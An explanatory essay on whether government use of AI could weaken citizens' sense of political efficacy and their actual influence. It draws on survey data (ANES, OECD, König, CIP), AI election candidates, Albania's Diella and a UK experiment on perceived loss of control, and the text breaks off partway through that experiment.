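# Could AI Weaken Citizens' Sense That They Can Influence Collective Decisions?

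## What does it mean to feel that you can influence collective decisions?

Political efficacy is a person's belief that they can understand and influence politics. Political scientists have measured it since 1952, partly because people who lack it tend to participate less, and partly because many scholars see a low level as a sign of trouble in a democracy. Governments now use AI systems to help decide who gets a benefit or a tax inspection, and citizens ask chatbots what a party stands for. Some researchers argue that states will listen less to their people once machines do most of the work that people used to do. Any of these changes could leave citizens feeling that laws, budgets and other collective decisions are made without them. Any of them could also reduce citizens' actual influence, which is a separate matter because people can misjudge how much influence they have.

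### The concept and the questions behind it

Angus Campbell, Gerald Gurin and Warren Miller introduced the idea of political efficacy in *The Voter Decides* (1954), their study of the 1952 American presidential election. *Political Efficacy* (Arzheimer, 2008), an encyclopedia entry, gives their definition as "the feeling that individual political action does have, or can have, an impact" on politics, so that doing one's civic duty is worthwhile. Because the definition includes "can have", someone who has never written to a politician still has efficacy if they think a letter would do some good.

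To measure the feeling, interviewers read people four statements and asked whether they agreed:

- "I don't think public officials care much what people like me think."
- "People like me don't have any say about what the government does."
- Voting is the only way for people like me to have a say.
- Politics and government sometimes seem too complicated for a person like me to follow.

Agreeing with any of the statements counts as a sign of lower efficacy. Campbell's group did not derive the statements from a theory. According to Arzheimer, the group simply found them interesting given the politics of the day, and later researchers had to work out what the answers measured.

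Robert Lane noticed in 1959 that the statements mixed two beliefs, and George Balch confirmed this with survey data fifteen years later. Internal efficacy is the belief that one is competent to understand politics and take part in it. The statement about complexity measures this. External efficacy is the belief that government and politicians respond to people like oneself. The statements about uncaring officials and having no say measure this. Researchers classified the statement about voting as a measure of internal efficacy, but it fits neither belief well, because a person might agree with it out of high regard for the vote.

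People can feel able to understand politics (internal efficacy) without believing that officials listen to them (external efficacy). A retired civil servant may follow every budget debate and feel sure that no minister cares what she thinks, while her neighbour may find politics baffling but assume that the people in charge have his interests at heart. Arzheimer notes that some theorists of democracy preferred citizens like the neighbour, because they thought a state would be most stable if the public had modest confidence in itself and a strong belief that officials listen. AI could plausibly push the two beliefs in opposite directions. A chatbot that explains a tax reform might raise internal efficacy while an automated benefits office lowers external efficacy, and an average of the two would hide both changes.

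A single statement about complexity was weak evidence of internal efficacy, so the American National Election Studies (ANES), the long-running academic survey of American voters that grew out of Campbell's work, added four more in 1988. Respondents say how much they agree that they feel well qualified to take part in politics, understand the important issues, could do as good a job in public office as most other people, and are as well informed as most. According to EMERGE, a catalogue of survey scales at the University of California San Diego, each statement has five answer options, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and the answers add up to a score between 0 and 16. *Measuring Internal Political Efficacy in the 1988 National Election Study* (Niemi, Craig and Mattei, 1991) found that answers to the four statements were closely correlated and measured something distinct from external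 efficacy and from trust.

Collective efficacy is the belief that citizens acting together can change what government does. Researchers measure it less often, and they have no standard wording for it comparable to the 1952 statements. This gap matters because most political aims depend on group action. A tenant may know that one complaint will achieve nothing and still expect a rent strike to work. The phrase "people like me" in the 1952 statements refers to a group, but not to that group organising.

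### What efficacy is not

Trust in government is the attitude that researchers most often confuse with efficacy. An ANES pilot report, *Subjective Political Efficacy and Political Trust*, traces the confusion back to the first surveys in the 1950s. The usual trust question asks how much of the time people can rely on the government in Washington to do what is right. A citizen can answer "most of the time" and still feel unable to influence what it does. Craig, Niemi and Shingles (1988), in *1987 Pilot Study*, designed new ANES questions to try to separate five attitudes: internal efficacy, external efficacy regarding the system of government, external efficacy regarding the people currently in office, and trust in each of the two. Separating the system from the people in office is useful for studying AI. If an agency hands its decisions to software and keeps the software through three changes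 of government, a citizen's complaint is with the system, and a question about current politicians may miss it.

Satisfaction with democracy depends heavily on who won the election. *Reassessing the winner-loser gap in satisfaction with democracy* (Daoust, Nemčok and colleagues, 2024) describes how people whose party enters government regularly report more satisfaction than people whose party ends up in opposition. Efficacy also varies somewhat with who won, as the figures below show. The two are still distinct, because a voter can be pleased with how the system works this year and still doubt that it gives people like them any say.

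Perceived control is the feeling that public decisions are in the hands of citizens and their representatives. It is the closest of the three to external efficacy, but the two can differ. Someone may believe that elected politicians are firmly in charge of AI but ignore people like him.

Many experiments on AI measure trust, satisfaction or perceived control, but not efficacy. If people trust a welfare office less after reading that an algorithm handles its cases, they may be worried about errors, privacy or what will happen to the clerks, and their belief in their own influence may not have changed.

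### How influential people feel now

In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, surveyed trust in public institutions in 33 member countries and five candidate countries. On average across the member countries, 68% of respondents said that voting influences what government does, but only 31% thought that people like them have a say in government decisions (OECD, 2026). According to the OECD summary of the results, 39% believed that taking part in a public consultation influences what government does.

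The first two figures can both be true because the questions differ. The question about voting concerns the electorate as a whole, while the other is about whether the political system "allows people like you to have a say in what the government does". Someone can believe that elections turn governments out and still expect the next government to pay no more attention to nurses, farmers or the young. The OECD concludes that voting alone is "no longer" enough for people to feel heard, but its own figures give little support to the idea that this has changed. In the 19 countries with data from all three rounds of the survey, the share who felt they had a say was 31% in 2021, 31% in 2023 and 32% in 2025.

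In the OECD's survey (2026), 69% of people who felt they had a say trusted their national government, compared with 22% of those who felt they had none. This gap was 47 points overall and ranged from 36 in Chile to 60 in Australia. It was far wider than the gap between supporters and opponents of the governing party (26 points) or between people without and with money worries (18 points). The survey also measured internal efficacy by asking people how confident they were in their own ability to take part in politics, and the gap in trust on that question was 27 points.

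These are correlations. Feeling heard may produce trust, trust may make people feel heard, and a government that performs well may produce both. Neither attitude should be used as a stand-in for the other, because roughly three in ten of those who felt they had a say did not report trusting the government, while more than a fifth of those who felt they had no say did. People who backed a governing party were more likely to feel they had a say (38%, compared with 25% of everyone else), but most of them still did not.

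### The long American decline

The United States has the longest record. Since 1952, the ANES has asked Americans whether they agree with the statements about uncaring officials and having no say. Its codebook, ANES (2026), explains how to turn the answers into an index of external efficacy. Agreeing with a statement scores 0, "neither agree nor disagree" scores 50, and disagreeing scores 100. A person's index is the average of their two scores.

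*Public opinion trends in American society* (Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues, 2026) puts the national average at 67.8 in 1952, 46.8 in 2000 and 22.1 in 2024. The average fell almost continuously, apart from a small rise in the 1990s. The decline extends to more advantaged people. According to the blog post *I don't make the rules, part 2* (Just the Social Facts, 2021), more than 90% of college graduates in the early years rejected the statement that people like them have no say, but agreement has since risen among both graduates and non-graduates, apparently faster among graduates.

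Could the fall be an artefact of changes in the survey? Two changes deserve a proper look.

Until 1988 people could only agree or disagree. Since then they have also had the option of "neither". Because that answer scores 50, it pulls the average towards the middle of the scale, and an average that has dropped to 22 has moved a long way past the middle. A little arithmetic puts a ceiling on the problem. Let D be the share of answers in 2024 that disagreed and N the share that chose "neither". Then, to a close approximation,

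100 × D + 50 × N = 22.1

so N can be at most 44.2%, and only if nobody disagreed at all. Now make the most generous assumption possible, that every person who chose "neither" would have disagreed under the old two-way format. The average becomes 100 × (D + N), which equals 22.1 + 50 × N and cannot exceed 44.2. Even this absurd case leaves 2024 more than 20 points below 1952. A more natural assumption is that people in the middle would have split as everyone else did, and in that case the true figure for 2024 is lower than 22. The fall between 1952 and 2000 is harder to defend in this way, since an average of 46.8 leaves room for a great many middle answers. The fall from 2000 to 2024 took place entirely under the newer format.

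The second change is in how people take the survey. For decades, interviewers questioned respondents face to face in their homes. The ANES added an internet sample in 2012, and by 2016 it conducted 3,090 interviews online and 1,181 face to face (ANES 2017). In 2020 it conducted none face to face. People may well be blunter about politicians online than in front of an interviewer, and the ANES leaves the 2012 internet cases out of its public guide to the trends because many of those answers differed significantly from the face-to-face ones. Druckman and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with only face-to-face interviews and found the same general trends. The move online may still explain part of the size of the drop, but it doesn't explain the direction.

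The ANES response rate also fell, from 70% in 1976 to 61% in 2000 and to 33% for the face-to-face survey in 2024. If people who refuse to take part feel less influential than those who accept, which seems likely, the real decline is steeper than the measured one. There were smaller irregularities as well, such as a slight rewording of the statement about officials, and in 2008 and 2012 only a random half of the sample heard the standard versions. None of these could plausibly explain a fall of 45 points.

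The decline is in external efficacy only. No single American series on internal efficacy runs from 1952 to the present, because the ANES replaced the agree-or-disagree statement about complexity with a question about how often politics seems too complicated. It is therefore much clearer that Americans feel ignored than that they feel less able to understand politics than their grandparents did.

Most of the decline came before modern AI, and the index had already lost 21 points by 2000. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the 2024 survey is the only one in the series that followed the spread of chatbots. The 2024 score of 22 is therefore not evidence that AI makes people feel powerless. Druckman and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including economic inequality and a changed media environment, but they did not test them. In 1976 Michael Robinson was quick to blame television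 for the drop in efficacy that had begun in the late 1960s, and scholars were still arguing about that explanation when Arzheimer wrote three decades later.

Evidence of an effect of AI would have to be more specific, such as a faster fall after a certain date, or a difference between people who deal with AI and otherwise similar people who do not. The OECD figures are a weak test for the first. The share who felt they had a say stayed level between 2021 and 2025, while hundreds of millions of people began to use chatbots. That makes a large and sudden effect across those 19 countries unlikely. AI could still be having a slow effect, or lowering the share in one group while a rise in another offsets it.

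### Influence itself

Actual influence is how far citizens' preferences and actions change collective decisions, whatever citizens believe about it. Establishing it requires knowing whether the government would have acted differently if people had wanted something different. Researchers cannot learn this by asking people how influential they feel, so they compare what people wanted with what governments did.

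Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made the best-known attempt in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They gathered 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that had asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each proposal they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, who stood in for the economic elite. They scored how powerful interest groups lined up for and against, and they checked whether the change took effect within four years. Then they put everything into one equation:

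chance of adoption = a + b₁ × (middle-income support) + b₂ × (affluent support) + b₃ × (interest-group alignment)

Each b measures how much the chance of adoption rises when that factor goes from its lowest to its highest value and the other two stay fixed. Middle-income support looked important on its own, with a coefficient of 0.64. With all three factors in the equation, its coefficient fell to 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the coefficients for affluent support and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary Americans often got what they wanted, but mainly when richer Americans wanted it too.

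Critics challenged the word "when". Middle-income and affluent support had a correlation of 0.78 across the proposals, which makes it hard to separate their influence with a regression. Omar Bashir ran simulations in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) suggesting that the method badly underestimates the influence of the middle. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien used a simpler method, counting cases. Majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%.

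Gilens answered this criticism in a 2015 reply to Peter Enns, who had made a related argument. He called the situation "democracy by coincidence", because a group that wins only when a stronger group shares its wishes has no power of its own, and will find this out when their wishes diverge. This seems right about what influence means, but 185 disagreements, many of them narrow, are not enough evidence for the estimate of near-zero influence. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that middle-income Americans mostly saw the same policy outcomes as affluent ones, while how much they did to bring those outcomes about remains uncertain. The coincidence matters for arguments about AI because it lasts only as long as the two groups want similar things.

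The study covers only the United States and includes only proposals that pollsters asked about. It also gives a single estimate for the two decades ending in 2002, so it cannot show whether Americans' influence fell along with their sense of it.

The feeling and the fact can combine in four ways. A local example for each:

| | Citizens' wishes change decisions | Citizens' wishes change little |
|---|---|---|
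| People feel influential | Residents object to a new road, the council drops it, and they know that their objection was the reason. | An AI assistant thanks every resident for a thoughtful comment on the road. The council has already signed the contract. |
| People do not feel influential | The council quietly reroutes the road after reading a local poll. Residents never learn why. | The council ignores the residents, and they know it. |

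A survey can show which row residents belong in, but not which column, because the residents whom the assistant thanked would give the same answers as the residents who stopped the road. To determine the column, someone has to look at the council's decisions and at what would have changed them.

To show that AI makes people feel less influential, researchers need to measure efficacy, ideally in a survey experiment that randomly assigns some people to read about or use an AI system and others to a version without one, then compares their answers. Showing that AI makes people less influential in fact requires a record of decisions and what citizens wanted in each case, either from before and after governments came to rely on AI or from places that rely on it to different degrees. Such records take years to build up, while experiments on feelings take weeks, which is one reason there is much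 more evidence on feelings.

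## Would people rather have experts or machines decide?

Losing influence matters most to people who want it. Some citizens find politics tiresome and would happily leave it to somebody competent. If most people felt that way, governments could hand decisions to AI without much protest. Citizens' external efficacy might still fall, because those who are glad to be rid of politics may correctly believe that people like them have no say, but they would not resent it. It therefore matters how many people want to hand decisions over, and which decisions.

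### Politics out of sight

The best-known account of the wish to leave decisions to experts is *Stealth Democracy* (2002), by the American political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse. They found that Americans would rather have impartial experts or business people run their democracy than take part in it themselves or see its workings too closely. *Technocratic attitudes* (Bertsou and Pastorella, 2016) quotes the book's definition of stealth democracy as a process that reaches decisions "efficiently, objectively and without commotion or disagreement". Stealth democrats need not want a dictator. They take arguments in the legislature as a sign that something has gone wrong, when the arguments may only mean that people want different things.

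Researchers later found the same attitude in Europe. *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government and politics* (König, 2022) cites figures showing that between a quarter and a third of Finns hold it, as do more than a third of people in Spain and the United Kingdom. In Finland and the Netherlands, it was most common among people with less education, less trust in politics and less satisfaction with it, according to Bertsou and Pastorella.

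The same studies also found growing support for direct democracy, in which citizens settle more questions themselves. This counts against the idea that people just want to be left alone, since people who want that do not ask for referendums. More plausibly, many respondents would like almost anyone other than the present politicians to decide, and so approve of both alternatives when an interviewer mentions them. If so, the wish to delegate comes partly from low external efficacy, because people who think politicians ignore them give up little when the politicians' power goes to someone else.

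Bertsou and Pastorella tested part of this reasoning with survey data on support for decisions by independent experts instead of elected politicians, collected in European Union countries before the euro crisis. People who thought well of democracy as a system tended to think less of rule by experts. People who distrusted their parliament, government and parties were more favourable to experts, whatever they thought of democracy in general. In 2008 the share of people with a positive view of expert decision-making ranged from about 20% in one member state to 90% in another, and it was above half in 19 of the 27. A country's past experience of rule by an authoritarian party helped to explain this variation.

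It is hard to know what those people were picturing, though presumably it wasn't software. Bertsou and Pastorella suggest that some had in mind a cabinet of unelected specialists, and others central bankers or officials in Brussels.

### Experts who draft and experts who decide

People can view experts favourably without being strongly committed to them, so Bertsou and Caramani set a harder test in *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*. The title is a reply to Michael Gove, the British minister who claimed during the 2016 Brexit campaign that people had had enough of experts. The two researchers surveyed citizens of nine European democracies about elitism, the view that a capable few should lead; expertise, the view that knowledge and science should guide decisions; and anti-politics, a dislike of parties and politicians. Using latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups respondents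 by the pattern of their answers, they found technocratic, populist and "party-democratic" groups, the last of which fits the traditional model of government by responsible parties.

About 12% of citizens belonged to the technocratic group. König reports that in the same research the share ranged from 6.5% in Germany to 19% in Greece. These figures are far below the majorities of 2008 because the group includes only people who combine faith in expertise with a belief in rule by the knowledgeable and a dislike of party politics. A person can say in a single interview that experts would decide well and that elected politicians should govern.

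Populists shared the technocrats' dislike of party politics and, to the surprise of Bertsou and Caramani, also wanted more expertise. The two groups differed over elitism. Praise for experts is therefore so common that it is weak evidence of who people think should have the final say. The technocratic citizens were also more educated than the populists, more interested in politics and more trusting of political institutions, which makes them unlike the stealth democrats of Finland and the Netherlands. Some people would let experts decide because they follow politics and think politicians do it badly, and others because they would rather not follow politics at all. AI might appeal to both, for different reasons.

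According to König's summary, Eri Bertsou's 2021 article *Bring in the experts?* found that citizens favour experts for designing policy and carrying it out, but not for making the decision. For example, a father may want doctors to draw up the vaccination schedule and nurses to run the clinics, but still want parliament to vote on whether to make the vaccine compulsory. Elections also give him more influence over that vote than over the other stages, although whoever drafts the options has already narrowed what parliament can choose.

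### Do people who like experts like AI?

König put the question about machines to 1,115 people from a German online panel, recruited to represent the population aged 18 to 74. Respondents first read a short description of AI with real examples of how it assists or replaces professionals outside politics. They then rated six uses of AI in government on a five-point scale, keeping in mind that the technology would probably improve. Their answers fell into three pairs, which correspond to three levels of authority:

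- **Administration:** AI handles routine tasks, or complex ones, in public offices.
- **Assistance:** AI informs political decisions, for example in ministries, or helps members of parliament to decide.
- **Replacement:** AI takes decisions that politicians would otherwise take, or stands in elections.

Among the Germans surveyed, support fell as AI was given more authority. Only its use in routine administration scored above the middle of the scale. Support for AI as a replacement was very low, although about 10% of respondents had a score of three or higher. Respondents distinguished between AI helping and AI deciding, much as Europeans do with human experts, but they were lukewarm about AI even as an adviser.

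König also examined whether people's views of democracy predict what they think of political AI, by measuring their agreement with five conceptions of democracy. The last column shows how each conception was related to support for replacement, after accounting for the other four and for many background characteristics.

| Conception of democracy | Central idea | Support for AI in place of politicians |
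|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Many views compete, and people can keep challenging those in power. | Lower (the strongest link) |
| Populist | Politics should carry out the people's true will as directly as possible. | Lower |
| Technocratic | Experts should find the best decision for the people. | No link |
| Post-democratic | Citizens should leave professional politicians to get on with governing. | Higher |
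| Majoritarian-relativist | All views are equally valid, and government should give people whatever they currently want. | Higher |

These conceptions made almost no difference to how people viewed AI in administration and assistance. General optimism about AI was by far the best predictor of those views. People who liked AI outside politics also tended to like it in a benefits office or a ministry. Optimism was less than half as strong a predictor of views on replacement.

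To explain why democratic ideals start to matter only at the top, König builds on an argument by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. An AI system finds the best way to reach a goal that somebody has already set, but much of politics is a dispute over the goal. Software can search for the bus timetable that carries the most passengers per euro, but somebody must first decide whether a village with eleven passengers is owed a bus. König thinks that respondents grasped this tension. The results fit that explanation, although nobody asked respondents for their reasons.

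König found no clear link between technocratic views and support for government by AI, although theorists had described government by AI as a natural extension of government by experts. König suggests that people who say they want experts in charge mean human experts. That may be right, but the survey could not test it, and the finding itself is tentative. The three statements used to measure technocratic views were only acceptably consistent with one another. When König used the first statement alone, or the first and third together, a weak positive link with support for AI appeared. Technocratic views were also positively linked to support for AI in an assisting role until the analysis adjusted for respondents' general opinion of AI. If faith in expertise is one reason people view AI favorably, that adjustment removed part of the effect it was meant to isolate. It is still safe to conclude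 that the number of people with technocratic views is a poor estimate of how many want to be governed by AI.

König deliberately left resentment of politicians out of the measure of populism and recorded it separately, so the populists who opposed AI were people who want the popular will put directly into practice. A detached system that computes the answer is a poor fit for that. Resentment itself was almost unrelated to support for AI. Of the measures of political discontent, only dissatisfaction with democracy was detectably linked to support for replacement, and only weakly. This is evidence against the idea that disillusioned voters turn to machines as a last resort.

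Respondents with post-democratic and majoritarian-relativist views were the most open to replacement by AI. They care more about what government delivers than about how it does so, which makes them the most likely to feel no loss if AI takes over. Respondents who were optimistic about AI in general also had higher political self-efficacy, a measure close to internal efficacy. In this sample, then, the people who felt unable to cope with politics were not the ones most enthusiastic about AI.

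König's article dates from 2022, although Cambridge University Press put it online again in January 2026. The respondents answered before ChatGPT existed. People have since become more familiar with AI, which has changed what they think it can do. Because general optimism drove support at the two lower levels, that support may have risen or fallen a good deal.

### Half of Europe for robot members of parliament?

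A 2021 poll by IE University in Spain produced very different results from König's. About half of Europeans approved of giving parliamentary seats to AI, ranging from about 45% in Germany and the Netherlands to 65% in Spain. IE announced the result under a headline about Europeans wanting to replace their members of parliament with robots.

König points out a problem with the question. IE asked whether people favoured reducing the number of national parliamentarians *and* giving those seats to an AI. Anyone who thinks parliament is too big, too expensive or full of lazy politicians has a reason to say yes, whatever they think of AI. A voter who wants fewer politicians would count as a supporter of AI legislators even if they had no view on AI, or found that part silly but thought the cut was worth it.

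A pollster could separate support for a smaller parliament from support for AI by asking a random third of the sample about a smaller parliament, another third about AI in existing seats, and the rest about both together. If the first and last groups gave similar answers, the AI would be adding nothing. Without such a comparison, the best check is König's survey, which asked Germans about AI taking politicians' decisions without also proposing a cut in the number of politicians. About 10% scored three or higher. The two surveys used different scales, but that can't fully explain a gap between 10% and 45% in the same country within about a year. IE's earlier poll, from 2019, had a headline figure of one in four Europeans. Support could have doubled in two years, but a change in the question is a more likely cause.

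### Better than my representative, but not instead of me

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that gathers public views on AI, gave people a wider choice. The ninth round of its Global Dialogues, online surveys in which participants also vote on one another's ideas, included 1,103 people from 69 countries. CIP recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. Two-thirds were under 35, and they were more urban and more digitally engaged than the world's population. CIP says the survey is not a representative poll. If anything, such a group would probably be friendlier to AI than the general public.

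When CIP asked people how they would most like community decisions handled, the most popular answer, at 49.7%, was an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Only 3.7% chose an AI that decides on their behalf, and 8.4% chose a human who does so. Yet 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives.

These figures are consistent, because people can believe that someone would decide better without wanting them to decide. A woman who considers her city councillors lazy and badly informed, for example, may well believe that a good AI would do better. But when CIP asks how she would like the decision made, the councillors are no longer the only alternative to the AI, and she prefers to decide for herself after the AI explains the budget. She ranks deciding for herself with an AI's help first, the AI second and the councillors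 last.

A little arithmetic shows how common some version of this must be. Suppose that everyone who chose an AI decision-maker also thought AI could outdo their representatives. Then, if the same people answered both questions,

36.6% − 3.7% = 32.9%

of participants believed that AI could decide better and still picked something else. That is nine in ten of the believers. The published figures do not reveal how many of them were among the 49.7%, and some may have preferred a human helper or no helper at all.

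When CIP asked participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% still said it should never set a criminal sentence and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, so competence was not the main objection. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with one explanation, that humans should make the decision because it affects them. Better technology would not resolve that objection, because it concerns who is entitled to decide.

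Some of the enthusiasm for deciding in person probably arises because choosing that option in a survey takes no effort. Answers shifted when CIP described the effort involved. Given a choice between a long in-person meeting and an AI that quickly reaches an answer by applying existing rules, 33.0% preferred the AI. That AI has less discretion, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 3.7%, but the preference seems to fit the stealth democrat, who wants the matter settled without a fuss. Only 9.5% would be comfortable with an AI attending a meeting in their place, while 26.6% would let one represent their arguments and 30.6% would let one generate them. The most popular option is also somewhat unrealistic, because nobody decides a community matter alone, and even a person with perfect information about the new bypass has one vote among thousands.

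Nearly half of the participants (48.7%) said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say was the belief that their view would change nothing, and 45.8% felt that their opinion counted for little or nothing in the venue that mattered most to them. Despite this low external efficacy, almost all participants refused to hand community decisions to AI. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who feel unheard will gladly give up the little say they have. However, CIP did not publish the discouraged participants' answers separately, so this group may have been somewhat more willing to delegate than the rest.

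For help with decisions on local taxes and resources, however, 47.8% wanted AI and 28.0% wanted humans. More participants also wanted help from AI than from humans on local services, everyday administration and rules for online content. Most participants (77.2%) expected to get involved more readily if an AI first gave them a personalised report explaining what the decision would mean for their household. People overestimate their own future civic participation, so the true effect would surely be smaller.

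### AI on the ballot

A few voters have been able to act on such preferences. *Synthetic political actors* (Malý, Sandri and Barberà, 2026) examines ten AI candidates and parties in eight countries. Election law generally requires candidates to be human, so each project that reached the ballot needed a person to stand for it. The projects differed in how much that person claimed to leave to the machine.

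| AI candidate | Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Steve (United Kingdom, 2024) | A digital replica of its creator, Steve Endacott, that took policy ideas from the public | 179 votes, last of 8 |
| VIC (United States, 2024) | Victor Miller ran for mayor as the chatbot's legal proxy | 327 votes, fourth of 6 |
| Lex AI (Brazil) | A joint human and AI candidacy for local office | 627 votes, not elected |
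| AI Mayor (Japan) | Human candidates stood as vehicles for an AI-centred programme | 2,761 votes for governor of Tokyo, 17th of 56 |
| Leader Lars (Denmark) | The chatbot leader of the Synthetic Party, which artists founded to represent non-voters | Too few signatures to reach the ballot |

The Synthetic Party argued that a large part of the Danish electorate has no real representation, and that an AI could combine those people's wishes into a programme. But the party did not collect enough signatures to get on the ballot, so its AI, Leader Lars, has no vote total.

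None of these elections tested only whether voters wanted a machine to govern. Candidates without money or a known party usually do badly, and voters avoid wasting their vote on them. Some of the ten projects were closer to art than to campaigning, and a vote for AI Steve was legally a vote for Steve Endacott. VIC did finish ahead of two rivals. Still, if half the public wanted AI in parliament, one would expect more than 179 people to vote for AI Steve, if only out of curiosity. Only one of the ten projects, Takahiro Anno's Team Mirai in Japan, won seats in a national parliament. It used AI to collect voters' views but kept human politicians in charge, and in 2026 it won 11 seats in the lower house with 3.8 million votes.

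### Albania's virtual minister

Albania appears to have gone much further than any of these candidates proposed. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, an AI system first used as a chatbot on the government's online services portal. Rama told a party assembly that decisions on public tenders would leave the ministries and be "passed into the hands of Diella", and that tendering would become "100% incorruptible", according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*.

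Diella's legal position was more modest from the first day. Newsday (2025) reported that Albania's president, Bajram Begaj, stopped short of calling the role a ministerial post. His decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the decree made Rama, the prime minister, personally responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", and that Albania's constitution allows only natural persons to be ministers.

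So far Diella has done little that anyone outside the government can confirm. In February 2026 it was technically still a chatbot, and the information technology specialist Besmir Semanaj told Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, that there was no public evidence of autonomous decisions. Later reports from the government's press office, the Media and Information Agency, describe plans. In *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister described AI in procurement as a goal for the following year. In a speech reported in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that work on the new procurement system was ready to begin. Diella is to oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids, but the agency says humans will still make the decisions.

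That is very different from what was promised in 2025, and it brings Albania close to the arrangement Europeans say they want with experts, in which the specialist prepares the decision and a person makes it. But Albanians did not ask for either version. Rama announced the first and revised it himself, so the case is not evidence that the public wanted an AI minister.

The Albanian case shows that people can have more influence over a decision than they feel they have. An Albanian builder who believed the original announcement would conclude that voters could no longer influence tenders, when in fact she could still vote out the politician responsible for them. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the avatar drew the opposition into debating it when they should have been debating the government's programme and legitimacy. He also worried about the message that parliament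 no longer needs to control the government because "pure intelligence can do it all". Citizens who accept that message may stop trying to find out who is in charge.

IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that by August 2026 prosecutors had accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella, the AI minister, of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders, and prosecutors had not yet indicted anyone.

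## What happens to people's sense of control when government uses AI?

Most governments use AI for routine tasks, such as checking tax returns for missing entries, sorting benefit applications or estimating how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. People can approve of this software and still feel uneasy about being subject to it. For example, a taxpayer may welcome a faster refund but feel that she has lost influence over another part of the state.

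### One more link in the chain

When one person does work on another's behalf, political scientists call the person who wants the work done the principal and the person who does it the agent. The agent usually knows more about the work and may not want quite the same thing, so the principal needs ways to check the work and to correct or replace the agent. A homeowner who hires a roofer, for example, knows less than the roofer about the work because she doesn't climb up to inspect the tiles.

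Representative government is a chain of these relationships. Voters elect a parliament, parliament supports ministers, ministers direct officials, and officials decide cases. Citizens are the final principal, since everyone else in the chain is supposed to act for them. An agency that uses AI to decide cases adds a link at the end furthest from voters.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, use this framework to predict how people will react. They don't assume that software has motives. A human agent may be lazy or self-interested, whereas an AI system can depart from its principal's wishes because its training data were biased or because somebody specified its goal badly. Either way, the principal has to notice the problem and be able to fix it. Wuttke and colleagues expect AI to make this harder in three respects:

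- **Assessability** is whether anyone can work out how the system reaches its decisions. Even trained administrators often cannot.
- **Dependency** is whether the government could take the work back. A tax office that dismisses its auditors loses the people who would recognise a bad assessment, and rebuilding that expertise gets harder every year.
- **Contestability** is whether a person can effectively challenge a decision and have it changed. A right to human review is worth little if the reviewer has 400 files to approve by five o'clock.

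These difficulties grow as the agent becomes more capable. The political scientist Kenneth Abbott and his co-authors call this the competence-control dilemma. Principals want capable agents, but an agent who knows far more than the principal is hard to monitor or overrule. A government that buys the best AI system available may therefore find that system the hardest to supervise.

Human bureaucracies have the same faults. It can be hard to find out why a planning office refused an application, for instance. AI also removes less human judgement than the theory might suggest. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) finds that staff still use their judgement when they interpret the software's output, supervise it or deal with exceptions. The same paper warns that discretion can move to places where fewer people see it. Caseworkers with access to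 predictive scores, for example, reported that the scores encouraged them to concentrate on "easier" clients. It is harder for clients to complain about a score that pushes every caseworker in the same direction than about one caseworker who prefers easy cases, especially if they don't know the score exists.

### Three imaginary systems

Wuttke and colleagues tested their predictions with a survey experiment in the United Kingdom. They recruited 1,201 people through Prolific, matched the sample to the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed 1,198 responses. Each person read three short descriptions of how the state might work, one on tax returns, one on welfare applications and one on bail decisions. They had to stay on each page for at least 30 seconds.

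Each description had five versions, and each person read a randomly chosen one. One version described human officials doing the work. Another described AI doing or supporting it, with faster processing and more consistent results. The other three repeated these benefits and added a paragraph about a single risk.

The risk paragraphs were alarming. In the tax version of the dependency text, the agency has laid off its auditors, cannot find the cause of a series of errors and is "at the mercy of the AI system". In the contestability text, officials sign assessments they have no time to read, and the AI conducts the first review of objections to its own decisions. Taxpayers get a human review only if they sue. In the assessability text, the manufacturer refuses to disclose the data and rules behind the system, and critics suspect the system of being lenient with the wealthy.

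After each description, people rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two measured perceived loss of control: that in this country "we are losing control over the important decisions of government", and that "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". The other two measured trust, by asking whether people can trust the government to "always act in the best interests of its citizens" and to "make quick and good decisions". These are the average scores across the three policy areas:

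| Version of the description | Trust in government | Perceived loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

People who read only about the benefits of AI trusted the government more than those who read about human officials did, but their sense of lost control was 0.36 points higher. When the text also described any of the risks, the sense of lost control rose much further, and trust fell below its level under human officials. Among people who read about human officials, 45.4% scored above the midpoint on loss of control, compared with 81.6% of those who read the version that added the risk of dependency.

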